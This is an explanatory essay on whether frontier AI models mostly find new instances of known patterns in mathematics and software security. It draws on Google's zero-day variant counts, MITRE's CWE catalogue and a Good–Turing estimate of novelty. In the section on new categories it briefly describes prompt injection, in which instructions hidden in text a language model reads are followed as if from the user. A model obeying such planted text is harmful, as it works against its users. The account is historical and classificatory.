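# Whether frontier AI models mostly find variants of known patterns, and what that means for forecasting

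## The claim and the argument behind it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. In 2025 and 2026, these models found security flaws in widely used software and settled open problems in mathematics. Anyone forecasting AI progress has to decide how much weight to give these results. Some researchers argue that the models succeed mostly by finding new instances of patterns that people had already written down, and that the results are therefore weak evidence about problems that need a new idea.

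Schneier on Security's essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) makes the claim clearly for mathematics. It sorts the AI results of the time into counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and known techniques that no expert had thought of using on the problem. It describes the systems as very strong at recombining ideas and weak at building "any deep and sustained new theory", but expects that to change "sooner rather than later". CSET's *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, presents the same observation as an advantage in software. Most flaws that people find each year resemble earlier ones, so a tool that generalizes from past examples suits the work.

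Others think the claim is already out of date. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said that a year earlier people had suspected "some fundamental obstruction" would keep models from going beyond their training data.

### How the models learn and how people test them

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers in two main stages. In pretraining, a program runs through an enormous body of text (web pages, books, computer code), and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The program then adjusts the numbers so that the piece that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text made of pieces x₁, …, x_T, it pushes down the sum

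−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is large when the model gave the actual text a low probability. A model with a low sum has picked up a great many regularities, among them what common programming mistakes look like and how standard proofs go.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rates the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of this depends on an *oracle*, an automatic check of whether a candidate answer is right, such as a crash detector or a proof checker. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, for example to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. Patel takes this as a sign that models do not learn the way people do, since people don't rehearse every program they might one day need. "Training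 data" therefore has to include the practice tasks as well as the text.

People compare models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of problems with a fixed scoring rule. The score is usually the share of problems solved, and it is a guide to other problems only to the extent that they resemble the ones in the set. A *distribution* describes which examples turn up and how often. A problem is *out-of-distribution* when it comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. For example, Finnish email is out-of-distribution for a spam filter trained only on English email.

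That boundary is hard to draw for a model trained on much of the internet, so some test builders invent their material. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, told Fast Company Middle East that the third version puts AI agents into simple video games without instructions, each unlike any other game. He said the agents have trouble with it because they "are reliant on memorization and retrieval".

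### Three grades of novelty

People in this dispute use "new" for discoveries of very different sizes, so it helps to fix three grades.

A *new instance* is a known pattern found in a new place. For example, a mushroom picker who knows chanterelles might find some in an unfamiliar wood. *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (Willison, 2024) reports that a Google security team used a system built around Gemini 1.5 Pro to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The flaw was a stack buffer underflow, in which a program accesses memory just before the space reserved for it. Programmers have been making that mistake for decades. The team preferred to give a model an old flaw as a starting point, on the theory that "there is probably another similar one somewhere". Security researchers call a flaw that closely resembles a reported one a *variant*.

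A *new combination* joins known parts to produce a result not seen before. Wheels and suitcases both existed long before anyone sold a suitcase on wheels. In software, an exploit, which is code that turns a flaw into a working attack, can be new even when all its components are familiar. CSET describes how attackers build browser exploits from reusable components. Some arrange the browser's memory so that the attack works reliably, and others repair the damage afterwards so that the browser keeps running.

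A *new kind* of result needs a method, construction or category that nobody had described before. Photography, for example, was a new method of making pictures. In software, a good candidate is Spectre, an attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. Spectre showed that wrong guesses leave traces from which an attacker can work out secret data.

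The boundaries between the grades are blurred. Spectre relied on timing tricks that specialists already knew, and a strict judge might call it a combination. CVE-2025-37899 is a case from the lower end. The security researcher Sean Heelan found it in the Linux operating system with OpenAI's o3 model, as he describes in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. Its label comes from *CVE*, the public catalogue of individual software vulnerabilities. The flaw was a *zero-day*, meaning that the software's makers did not know of it when Heelan found it. It is a "use-after-free", an old type of flaw in which a program goes on using memory it has already given up. That type has its own entry in *CWE*, the public catalogue of kinds of software weakness, to which analysts assign CVEs. Heelan writes that spotting this flaw requires reasoning about several simultaneous connections to a server and the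 objects they share. Judged by its type, it is still a new instance, because the grades describe the result and not the reasoning needed to find it.

Mathematicians make a similar distinction at a higher level. Aschieri's *What Is Creativity?* separates "analytic" intelligence, which modifies and combines known concepts, from "synthetic" intelligence, which forms new concepts of general value. Aschieri thinks frontier models already have abundant analytic intelligence, in some cases beyond the human level.

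### New relative to what

Whether something is new depends on what one compares it with. A beginner's first buffer overflow is new only to the beginner. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes results that were new relative to all published knowledge. Mathematicians tried Google's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems and improved slightly on the best known solution for 23. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, still thought that an expert in the right area might have reached any one of those 23 improvements in a few months.

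Strictly, the claim about frontier models is about a third reference set, the model's own training data. Outsiders can rarely inspect that data, so they use published knowledge as a substitute. But a model may have trained on practice problems that no journal printed, or may never have seen an obscure paper that a specialist would count as prior work. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) points out that an idea that strikes an expert as original may already be in the training data, as the product of another mathematician's deep thought. Gowers also notes that experts tend to be amazed at first and then, on a closer look, judge that the approach was "not all that novel". Their judgement changes partly because they first compare the approach with what they had thought of themselves, and then with what the field already had.

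### The argument in steps

The case for discounting the record has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Most frontier successes are new instances or close combinations of known parts.
2. Skill at these does not carry over to problems that need a new kind of idea.
3. The future capabilities that matter need new kinds of idea.
4. So forecasts that extrapolate present results overstate what is coming.

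The conclusion needs all three premises. Someone who gives each premise a 70 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should give all three together about a 34 percent chance. It also helps to decide beforehand what evidence would count against each premise. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics name an AI achievement that would alarm them, then promptly name a later one when AI reaches it.

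**Premise 1** is a claim about proportions, so a single brilliant exception would not refute it. The CSET analysis supports it for security, as does the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl on daniel.haxx.se (2026). A commenter under Schneier (2026), *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting*, made the point more rudely, writing "just instances in existing classes by a random process". A substantial share of AI results that specialists cannot trace to earlier work would count against the premise, as would a run of AI-found flaws that fit no existing category.

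But any such count must be compared with a human baseline. CSET also notes that a new class of vulnerability is a rare find for anyone. If 99 in 100 human discoveries are also of familiar kinds, the same figure for AI is not evidence of a special weakness. Developers quoted in LWN (2026) say they have found no category of flaw that people can find and Anthropic's Mythos Preview model cannot, and this finding is compatible with premise 1.

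The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Chollet (2025) says in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the same idea by saying that a model can apply a pattern to new points between or beyond the ones it has seen, but does badly when the answer lies along a dimension missing from the data.

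Gowers suggests that models can draw on a great deal of mathematics and work fast, so they can try many unpromising ideas until one works. That strategy fails when a problem needs a long chain of steps. If each step offers ten plausible moves, five steps make 100,000 paths, which a machine can search, but twenty steps make 10²⁰, which it cannot. Somebody with the judgement to discard all but two moves at each of the twenty steps would have only about a million paths to search. Gowers suspects that models lack this "nose" for a promising direction, partly because published proofs leave out how mathematicians found them, but thinks it may well emerge with further training.

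Gowers also says that an AI proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would settle the matter for him. That problem asks how many points one can choose in a high-dimensional grid, three points wide in each direction, with no three in a line. The solution far surpassed earlier bounds by a method unlike anything Gowers had considered, and other mathematicians rushed to use that method. A possible example arrived within two months. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard even to solve approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found much of the text unclear on a first reading, with "lots of name dropping of previous work". When Aaronson wrote, almost nobody had understood the proof, so it was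 too early to tell whether its method was new or whether other mathematicians would use it.

Broader evidence would also count against premise 2. If models that improve on familiar tasks improve about as much on tasks designed to be unfamiliar, then skill carries over, whatever the mechanism.

**Premise 3** is more about the world than about the models. A commenter on *METR’s 14h 50% horizon impacts the economy more than ASI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, states it bluntly, writing that on the path to superintelligence "everything interesting is locked behind conceptual insights". The commenter expects AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2, not 10. A tenfold speed-up from AI that contributed only routine engineering would count against the premise, and so would serious harm from familiar abilities at scale. Another commenter there worries about such harm, listing economic,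 military and biological dangers that better automation could bring before any superintelligence exists. The premise is much weaker for forecasting cyberattacks or office work than for forecasting superintelligence.

**The conclusion** concerns forecasts such as those based on the time horizon measured by METR, an independent evaluation group. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model's success rate drops to 50 percent. Forecasters extend the trend in this measure. *A Bear Case*, a sceptical forecast from 2025, rejects the larger inference and predicts that none of the known routes of progress will lead to artificial general intelligence.

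Some of the track record of extrapolations counts against the sceptics. Cole Wyeth conceded a bet on task lengths to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who in Wyeth's words "easily won". But a bet on task lengths tests whether a measured trend continues, while the conclusion is about the further step from the measured tasks to different ones. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* shows that a forecaster can accept the distinction between familiar and novel work and still expect fast progress. It predicts enormous time horizons by the end of 2026 for software tasks that are easy to check and need little "novel ideation". It separately puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30 percent, up from about 15 percent.

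### Why software security is a useful test

Few fields record their discoveries as well as software security does. CVE gives each published vulnerability its own entry, and CWE provides a list of weakness types that predates the discovery, so a researcher can check whether a flaw fits a known category without relying on anyone's impression of how new it is.

Claims are also easy to check. In *fuzzing*, a program feeds masses of odd inputs to the software under test and watches for crashes. If a crash is not enough evidence, a finder can write a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates the attack. CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source projects, asks finders for one in its guidance *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), because it separates code that is vulnerable now from code that might be vulnerable in theory. The project's maintainers then decide whether the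 report deserves a CVE. AISLE, which builds an AI system for finding flaws, says in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* that it tested the system on live software because no benchmark was good enough and because maintainers are strict judges.

Security is also the field where pattern matching should do best. According to an argument Willison quotes, frontier models have "the complete library of documented 'bug classes'" before anyone gives them a task. A model may therefore find only familiar flaws because looking for them works well in security, and the same result would not automatically hold in mathematics. The tools used to check for flaws also favor familiar kinds. CSET points out that even an AI-driven fuzzer can find only certain types of vulnerability, and that it misses flaws in business logic that appear only when one system interacts with another. A new kind of flaw that causes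 no crash could go undetected and never enter the record.

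## How often attackers' new vulnerabilities are variants of old ones

Google's data is the closest thing in security to the human baseline that premise 1 needs. Its researchers keep a list of zero-days that attackers have used against real targets since mid-2014. For 2020 and 2022, they also counted how many were variants of publicly known flaws. Many of the attackers are well-funded professionals. In *We're All in this Together*, Stone, Semrau and Sadowski (2024) could establish a motive for 58 of the zero-days that attackers used in 2023, and traced 48 of those to government espionage or to companies that sell spyware to governments.

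### Searching outward from a known flaw

*Variant analysis* is the search for flaws similar to a known one. The researcher first identifies the root cause, which is the underlying error rather than the particular way someone triggered it. They then describe that cause in general terms and look for other places that fit the description, by reading code or by adjusting a fuzzer that missed the flaw the first time. They also have to check each match, since some will be harmless.

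Whether a new vulnerability counts as a variant depends largely on how broadly the researcher states the cause. Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* gives an example from FreeType, a library that programs use to draw fonts. In 2014 a researcher reported that FreeType could reserve too little memory for an image inside a font because of an integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too big for the space that holds it. The developers limited the image's dimensions. In 2020 attackers exploited the same function, which could still reserve too little memory because it cut large numbers short before checking them. A single earlier check would have prevented both flaws.

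Someone searching for calculations that can overflow would have missed the 2020 flaw, but someone searching for functions that use dimensions without checking them would probably have found it. A description as broad as "the program mishandles memory" would fit a large share of known flaws and be little help in finding the next one.

### Four ways to resemble an earlier flaw

People use "variant" loosely for at least four relations between an earlier flaw and a later one. These relations differ in how much knowing about the earlier flaw helps someone find the later one.

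Incomplete fixes help attackers the most, because developers block one route to a flaw but leave another open, and the attacker already knows where to look. A 2019 Microsoft patch for JScript, a component of Internet Explorer, did not even block the original route, so the code that demonstrated the flaw still worked. Later changes can also undo a fix. Stone (2022) describes a flaw in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, that developers fixed in 2013 and a later change reopened in 2016. Attackers were using it by the first half of 2022. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) found that most incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, were modest changes and that the follow-up patches tended to be smaller still.

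Programmers also repeat mistakes in different parts of the same program. In September 2019 a researcher reported a use-after-free in the code that decodes audio in Chrome for Android. Seven months later, attackers were found exploiting what Stone calls "essentially the same bug" in a neighbouring component. Finding a repeat like this still requires a search, but the person searching already knows what kind of mistake to look for.

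The same mistake can turn up in another program. Apple and Microsoft each took a copy of Adobe's font software more than 20 years ago and developed it separately. A researcher reported a flaw in Microsoft's copy in 2014, and in 2020 attackers used a very similar one in Apple's. To get from the first flaw to the second, somebody has to realize that both programs came from the same code.

Finally, two flaws may share only a category, such as two use-after-free flaws in unrelated code. This relation is so loose that it easily produces high figures. *Unsafe and Unused?* (2026), a study of seven mature open-source projects, measured how often a vulnerability had the same CWE type as one that developers had already fixed. The figure for Linux was 68.4 percent outside the kernel's general-purpose "utility" files. No other project exceeded 44 percent. Part of the gap may reflect Linux's long record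 of past flaws, which gives a new one more chances to match.

Google's variant counts cover incomplete fixes and repeated mistakes, whether in the same program or in another. A shared category is not enough.

### What Google counted

Stone counted six of the 24 zero-days that defenders detected in 2020 as variants. Google published no formal threshold for calling something a variant, but Stone named the predecessor of each of the six and described how the two differed, sometimes line by line. One Windows flaw differed from a 2019 zero-day only in the type of message that triggered it.

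Stone acknowledges that two of the six are debatable. Stone doubted that anyone had exploited the Firefox flaw, but kept it on the list because the official advisory said that attackers had. For the Apple font flaw, Stone was not sure that Apple should have picked up a fix to Microsoft's separate copy. Dropping the Firefox flaw from the list and no longer counting the Apple flaw as a variant leaves 4 of 23, or 17 percent.

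| Period | Zero-days detected | Variants | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% | 12–45% |
| 2021 | 58 | no count | – | – |
| 2022, to 15 June | 18 | at least 9 | at least 50% | 29–71% (for 9 of 18) |
| 2022, whole year | 41 | 17 | 41% | 28–57% |

Stone's mid-year overview counted nine variants among the 18 zero-days from early 2022. Four of the nine followed zero-days that attackers had used in 2021. For the whole year, *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023) counted 17 variants among 41 zero-days. If all nine early cases stayed in the final count, eight of the 23 later zero-days were variants, or about 35 percent, compared with 50 percent in the mid-year overview.

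Google writes in its full review of 2022 that the share "has continued to rise" since 2020. The numbers are too small to establish a rise. Suppose each year's zero-days are a random sample from a larger stream of attacks, and that a fixed share of the stream are variants. For k variants among n zero-days, with p = k/n, a standard 95 percent interval for that share (the Wilson interval, which the table uses) is

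[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

The intervals for 2020 and 2022 overlap from 28 to 45 percent, which does not by itself rule out a real change. A direct comparison of the two years is also inconclusive, because chance would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five if the underlying share had stayed the same.

Even this understates the uncertainty, because the formula treats zero-days as independent, but they come in clusters. One attacker was behind four related JScript zero-days between 2018 and 2020. The five zero-days that defenders caught in Microsoft's Exchange email server in 2021 belonged to only two campaigns.

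Google offers four possible reasons for the higher share. Attackers may be exploiting more variants, or developers may be fixing flaws less thoroughly. Defenders may also have become better at recognizing variants, or at catching attacks that use them. The last two would raise the share even if attackers' behavior hadn't changed.

Google's total for 2022 also rose from 41 to 62 when it merged its records with those of Mandiant, a security company it had bought. Nobody has published a classification of the additional 21. Assuming that the original 41 are all among the 62, the variant share could be as low as 27 percent, if none of the additions is a variant, or as high as 61 percent, if all are.

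### What counted as novel in 2021, and what came after 2022

For 2021, Google assessed the novelty of zero-days instead of counting variants. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, Stone (2022) found that only two of the 58 zero-days stood out as novel. Both belonged to FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones through Apple's iMessage. The first flaw was an ordinary integer overflow, but the exploit impressed Stone because the attackers built a small working computer out of the logical operations in an image format. They used the second zero-day to escape the sandbox, the barrier that confines a program, through errors in the software's logic alone, whereas attackers normally corrupt memory.

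Even in the year's most admired attack, one of the two flaws was a new instance of a very old type. The exploit built on it was at least a new combination, and perhaps a new kind of exploit.

Stone calls the other 56 zero-days "pretty 'meh' or standard", but only some were variants in the narrow sense. A macOS flaw, for example, closely resembled one that attackers had used in 2020, and two researchers had already found it through variant analysis of the earlier flaw. Others were just familiar types of error in parts of the software that researchers had studied before.

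No continuous series of figures for the share of zero-days that are variants runs past 2022. The review for 2023 covers 97 zero-days but gives no share. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), which covers 90 from 2025, gives none either, though it refers to "known, yet prolific, problems". It also describes an Android flaw whose class and route of attack "may be new publicly", although Google had previously seen attackers take the same route with other flaws.

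Newer evidence addresses related questions. Markovic (2026), in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, reports that a growing share of fixes later prove incomplete or open to bypass. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerabilities in packages for the JavaScript system Node.js, measures the share of security advisories that concern the same package and the same CWE type as an earlier flaw that a working patch had already closed. This is a looser match than a variant but a closer one than a shared category. The share was between 1 and 10 percent in every year through 2024, then 14 percent in 2025 and 45 percent (125 of 278 advisories) in 2026.

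The jump is large, but the data cover published flaws rather than attacks, and the repeated flaws may be in quite different code. One thorough audit of a package can also reveal several related flaws, which would produce the same pattern.

### What the counts leave out

Google can count only the attacks that somebody catches. In the review for 2019, Stone concluded that defenders were missing too many attacks for the data to support significant claims about attackers' methods. More than half of that year's 20 zero-days were in Microsoft products, probably because people have been building detection tools for Windows the longest. From mid-2014 to the end of 2019, the list included only one Android zero-day, which defenders learned about from documents without ever catching the exploit.

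By the end of 2021, the list still included no attacks that exploited a processor flaw such as Spectre. Attackers may never have used one, or they may have done so without anyone noticing.

Defenders also use known flaws to detect attacks. According to Stone, a use-after-free from ten years ago looks much like one from today, so defenders know the signs. Errors in a program's logic differ from one design to the next and are harder to spot. People who catch one zero-day also look for variants of it. *ZDI Threat Hunting 2024* (Girnus, 2025) reports that a threat-hunting team at the Zero Day Initiative found further variants in 2024 of the zero-days it had caught. Variants therefore probably make up a larger share of detected attacks than of all attacks.

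Google's data also somewhat understates how much attackers rely on known flaws. Google can match a zero-day only to a public predecessor, and it often lacks the details to do so. Exploit samples were publicly available for just five of the 58 zero-days from 2021. Some attackers also use flaws that others have found instead of new ones. In 2022, they broke into Android phones through flaws that were already public, because phone makers had not yet passed on the fixes. Google considers it unclear whether such flaws should count as zero-days.

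A high variant share may also reflect the state of the defences more than the limits of attackers' ability. Attackers want access to a target, so they have no reason to look for a new method while an old one still works. The JScript attacker used the same exploitation method four times because it kept working. When defenders blocked an easy method, attackers found others. After Chrome's developers introduced a protection against use-after-free flaws, Stone and colleagues recorded no attack on Chrome that used one in 2023, for the first time since Chrome zero-days began to appear. Attackers shifted towards Chrome's JavaScript engine and components that the browser shares with other software.

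### The human base rate

The reviews give two rates for people, depending on the definition used. In the two years with a full count, between a quarter and two-fifths of detected zero-days were variants in the narrow sense, with 41 percent in 2022. In the broad sense of following known patterns, the rate was 97 percent in 2021, or 56 of 58 zero-days. A finding that 95 percent of AI-discovered flaws follow known patterns would be comparable to the 97 percent. Comparing it with the 41 percent would make AI look far more derivative than people only because the definitions differ.

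Attackers and defenders also keep finding the same flaws independently. Google cannot measure how often this happens but believes it is becoming more common, partly because researchers read the same publications and get similar ideas from them. So skilled humans draw on the same known patterns too.

Novelty is so rare among human attackers that its absence from a short list of AI finds is weak evidence that AI is less original than they are. If an AI system's finds were novel at the rate Stone found for 2021, 2 in 58, the chance of seeing no novel ones in 30 finds would be (56/58)³⁰, or about 35 percent. It would take about 86 finds to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. The human rate is also very uncertain, since both novel zero-days came from the same attack.

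A high share of variants among the vulnerabilities AI finds would therefore not set AI apart from people, but it would not show that AI can find the rarer flaws that aren't variants either. The share also depends on how researchers set up the search. When a model starts from an old flaw, as in Google's Big Sleep work, variants are the expected result. A fairer comparison would give people and AI systems the same code and the same amount of time, and apply one definition of a variant to both sets of findings.

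## What vulnerability categories can show about novelty

Google's counts depended on researchers' judgments of how similar two flaws were. The CWE catalogue seems to offer a more objective test, under which a flaw can be a new kind only if no existing entry describes it. By this test, almost every flaw found is a new instance of a known kind, but this is partly because of how people build and use the catalogue.

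### How the catalogue works

MITRE, the American nonprofit that runs both CVE and CWE, built the CWE catalogue from examples. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* describes a 2006 forerunner in which researchers sorted more than 1,500 vulnerabilities into about 290 types. Version 5.0 of CWE came out on 28 October 2026 with 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

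The weaknesses form a hierarchy with four levels, which MITRE calls, from broadest to most specific, Pillar, Class, Base and Variant. A stack-based buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory on the stack, is a Variant. (This use of "Variant" is unrelated to variants of reported flaws.) The Base above it covers writing outside the intended memory, wherever that memory is. The Class above that covers any operation that goes outside a block of memory. The Pillar covers mishandling a resource at any point in its life, which includes mistakes such as leaving files open. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* recommends classifying vulnerabilities at the two most specific levels, and using a Class only when nothing more precise fits.

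The organization that publishes a CVE record, called a CVE Numbering Authority, often chooses its category. Many of these authorities are software makers, which know their own code best. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and analysts at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government service, can add a category afterwards. Numbering authorities supplied a category for 67 percent of the records in MITRE's 2025 analysis, up from 53 percent the year before.

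Anyone can propose a new category. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2025), a proposal starts as a form and then moves to a public repository, where others can comment on it. An entry can take a lot of work. MITRE thanked 26 people for helping with one that appeared in October 2026, on chip designs that behave differently in simulation than in the circuit generated from them.

### A few old mistakes dominate

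MITRE publishes a yearly list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. It scores each weakness by

100 × F × S,

where F is the number of vulnerabilities in the category and S is their average severity, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The 2025 list was the latest as of late November 2026. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* puts cross-site scripting first, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another person's browser through a website they both use. SQL injection is second. It lets an attacker type text into a form, for example, and have a database carry it out as a command. Both are decades old.

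The analysis covered 39,080 vulnerabilities from June 2024 to June 2025, and the 25 weaknesses were assigned 28,336 times. Because a vulnerability can have several categories, the share of vulnerabilities with at least one of these weaknesses may be below 73 percent. But the next 15 weaknesses were assigned only about 3,200 times in total, according to MITRE's figures for ranks 26 to 40, so the average weakness on the main list had more than five times as many assignments as the average one in that group.

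Attackers also rely heavily on old mistakes, though not always the most common ones. Cross-site request forgery, which tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request, is third on the list, but MITRE counted no exploited vulnerabilities of that type. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* that 41.5 percent of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belong to weaknesses that have made the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. CISA also found that three of today's ten most common weaknesses would have counted as "unforgivable" in 2007 under a standard from that year, which covers well-documented mistakes that have an obvious route of attack and are trivial to exploit.

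Memory errors have long been the largest group of vulnerabilities in large C and C++ programs, because those languages leave programmers to manage memory themselves. Google (2025) uses a 70 percent share as the industry norm. ThreatDown reports that Android's share fell from 76 to 24 percent over six years, using data that include critical and high-severity flaws from Android's security bulletins. The share dropped below 20 percent in 2025, according to Google figures covering Android code in all its main languages. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the yearly number of memory flaws had already fallen from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50.

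Google achieved this largely by writing new code in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. The mix of categories could change without the people searching Android for flaws becoming more original, because the code now contained different flaws. The categories of flaws that AI systems find also depend on both what is in the code and what the systems can recognize. Even a system able to recognize a new kind of flaw can't find one in a program that doesn't contain it.

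### How often new categories appear

The CWE catalogue has grown by 148 weaknesses in seven years, from 808 in September 2019 (MITRE, 2019). Almost three-quarters of that growth came by the end of 2020, when MITRE was extending CWE to hardware. MITRE's *News & Events* (2020) announced 20 hardware and six software weaknesses in one December release. In the more than five years since, the total has risen by only 28. MITRE's *News & Events* (2024) and later announcements list the recent increases.

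| Release | Weaknesses in CWE | New in that release |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 808 | – |
| December 2020 | 916 | 26, of which 20 for hardware |
| February 2024 | 938 | 4, on processor speculation |
| July 2024 | 939 | 1, on unchecked AI output |
| November 2024 | 940 | 1, on prompt injection |
| April 2025 | 943 | 3 |
| April 2026 | 944 | 0 |
| October 2026 | 956 | 16, with 3 old ones withdrawn |

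The three releases from July 2024 to April 2025 added five weaknesses, or about one new category for every 7,800 of the 39,080 vulnerabilities from roughly the same period. In 2026, MITRE added 16 weaknesses, and the year's CVEs had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). The ratio is similar, at one new category for a little over 6,000 vulnerabilities.

A new category can describe an old kind of flaw, so these ratios don't measure how often new kinds of flaw are discovered. One of the three weaknesses from April 2025 is "Reliance on HTTP instead of HTTPS", which means using an unencrypted web connection where an encrypted one should be used. Programmers have had the encrypted alternative since the 1990s, but the mistake had no entry of its own until 2025.

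### How long a new kind takes to get an entry

Spectre, a vulnerability that leaks secrets from processors, became public in January 2018. MITRE's general entry for such leaks, *CWE-1420*, covers information exposed during "transient execution", when a processor runs instructions early and then discards the results. CVE Find's *CWE-1420 Detail* shows that an Intel employee submitted the entry in September 2023 and that MITRE released it on 29 February 2024, more than six years after Spectre's disclosure. Most of that time passed before the submission.

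In the meantime, analysts could use a narrower entry for data that transient execution leaves in a processor's internal state. CVELogic's *CWE-1342* gives the entry's submission date as September 2021. Analysts have filed at least two later Intel flaws under that entry.

Prompt injection got its entry sooner. In this attack, somebody hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Simon Willison named the attack in September 2022. In July 2024 MITRE was still filing an example of it under existing weaknesses. It added a dedicated entry, CWE-1427, that November, 26 months after Willison named the attack. If an AI system discovered an equally new kind of flaw at the end of 2026 and MITRE took as long as it did in these two cases, the entry would appear between early 2029 and early 2033.

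Even when a weakness has its own entry, the count can be misleading. vuln.today's *CWE-1427*, a page on an independent tracking site, showed only 17 vulnerabilities under prompt injection in November 2026. One of them, a flaw in an installer for building-control software that lets an attacker substitute a malicious file, has no apparent connection to language models. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a flaw in Amazon's coding tool Kiro that Amazon filed under both prompt injection and command injection, a much older weakness. If Amazon had filed it only under command injection, which also fits, the flaw would look like another case of a familiar mistake.

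### The Good–Turing estimate

There is a standard way to estimate how likely the next item is to belong to a category that hasn't turned up yet. Alan Turing devised it while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If there are N items, and n₁ categories appear exactly once among them, then

P(next item belongs to an unseen category) ≈ n₁/N.

For example, suppose a naturalist nets 100 butterflies, and five of them are each the only one of their species in the net. If the naturalist lines them up in random order, the last one is the first of its species only if it is one of those five, so the chance is 5 percent. The next butterfly caught is in almost the same position as the last one in the line, so its chance of belonging to an unseen species is also about 5 percent.

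The general argument is just as short. If category i has probability pᵢ, the chance that item N belongs to a category missing from the first N − 1 items is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹,

and the expected number of categories that appear exactly once among N items is N times this sum.

If, for illustration, 40 categories appear exactly once among 100,000 vulnerabilities, the estimate is 40/100,000, or 0.04 percent. About 40 of the next 100,000 vulnerabilities would then belong to categories not seen in the first 100,000.

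The formula assumes that the next items come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. That assumption is questionable for vulnerabilities because both the code and the tools for searching it keep changing, as Android's move to Rust shows. The formula also assumes that people would recognize a new category, but an analyst who files a vulnerability normally has to pick from the weaknesses already in CWE. The "unseen" categories in the calculation are therefore existing entries that nobody has used, such as an obscure hardware weakness. The 0.04 percent would be the chance that the next vulnerability falls under one of those entries. The chance that it is a kind of flaw nobody has described could be higher or lower.

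### How filing hides novelty

Until 2025, MITRE's method for the Top 25 made new kinds of flaw especially hard to see. MITRE converted every assignment to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses. If an assignment was outside that set, MITRE replaced it with its nearest ancestor in the set, or dropped it if it had none. An unusual flaw was therefore more likely than an ordinary one to end up under a broad heading or be dropped. In 2025 MITRE began to use the assignments without converting them. That year it also began to use a language model to suggest more precise categories for doubtful records, but these too came from the existing catalogue.

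CWE also classifies the weakness, not the attack. Anyone counting categories would see the first flaw in FORCEDENTRY, an iPhone attack, only as an integer overflow and would miss the exploit that made the attack remarkable.

The level of detail matters even more. MITRE filed 219 vulnerabilities from the 2025 data under "improper privilege management". The earlier method, which folded more specific weaknesses into that category, would have produced a count of 633 from the same data.

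Whether prompt injection counts as new depends on how general the categories are. MITRE's title for *CWE-1427* is "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", and the titles for cross-site scripting and SQL injection also begin with "Improper Neutralization". In all three, a system treats somebody's data as instructions. Prompt injection was a new instance of an old mistake at that level of generality, but a new category at the more specific Base level. The usual remedy for SQL injection is to keep commands and data separate, which does not work for a model that processes both as one stream of text.

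The Good–Turing estimate of novelty also depends on the level of category used. CWE has only ten Pillars, and among 100,000 vulnerabilities each would probably appear many times, so the estimate would be zero. If analysts instead treated every pairing of a weakness with a software product as its own category, and 30,000 pairings appeared only once (again an illustrative figure), the estimate for the same vulnerabilities would be 30 percent.

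A practical reason to prefer the Base level is that MITRE defines a Base weakness as detailed enough to suggest specific methods of detection and prevention. If a flaw fits one, defenders probably already know how to look for others like it. A Pillar is too broad to suggest such methods, and pairing a weakness with a product separates flaws that call for the same remedy.

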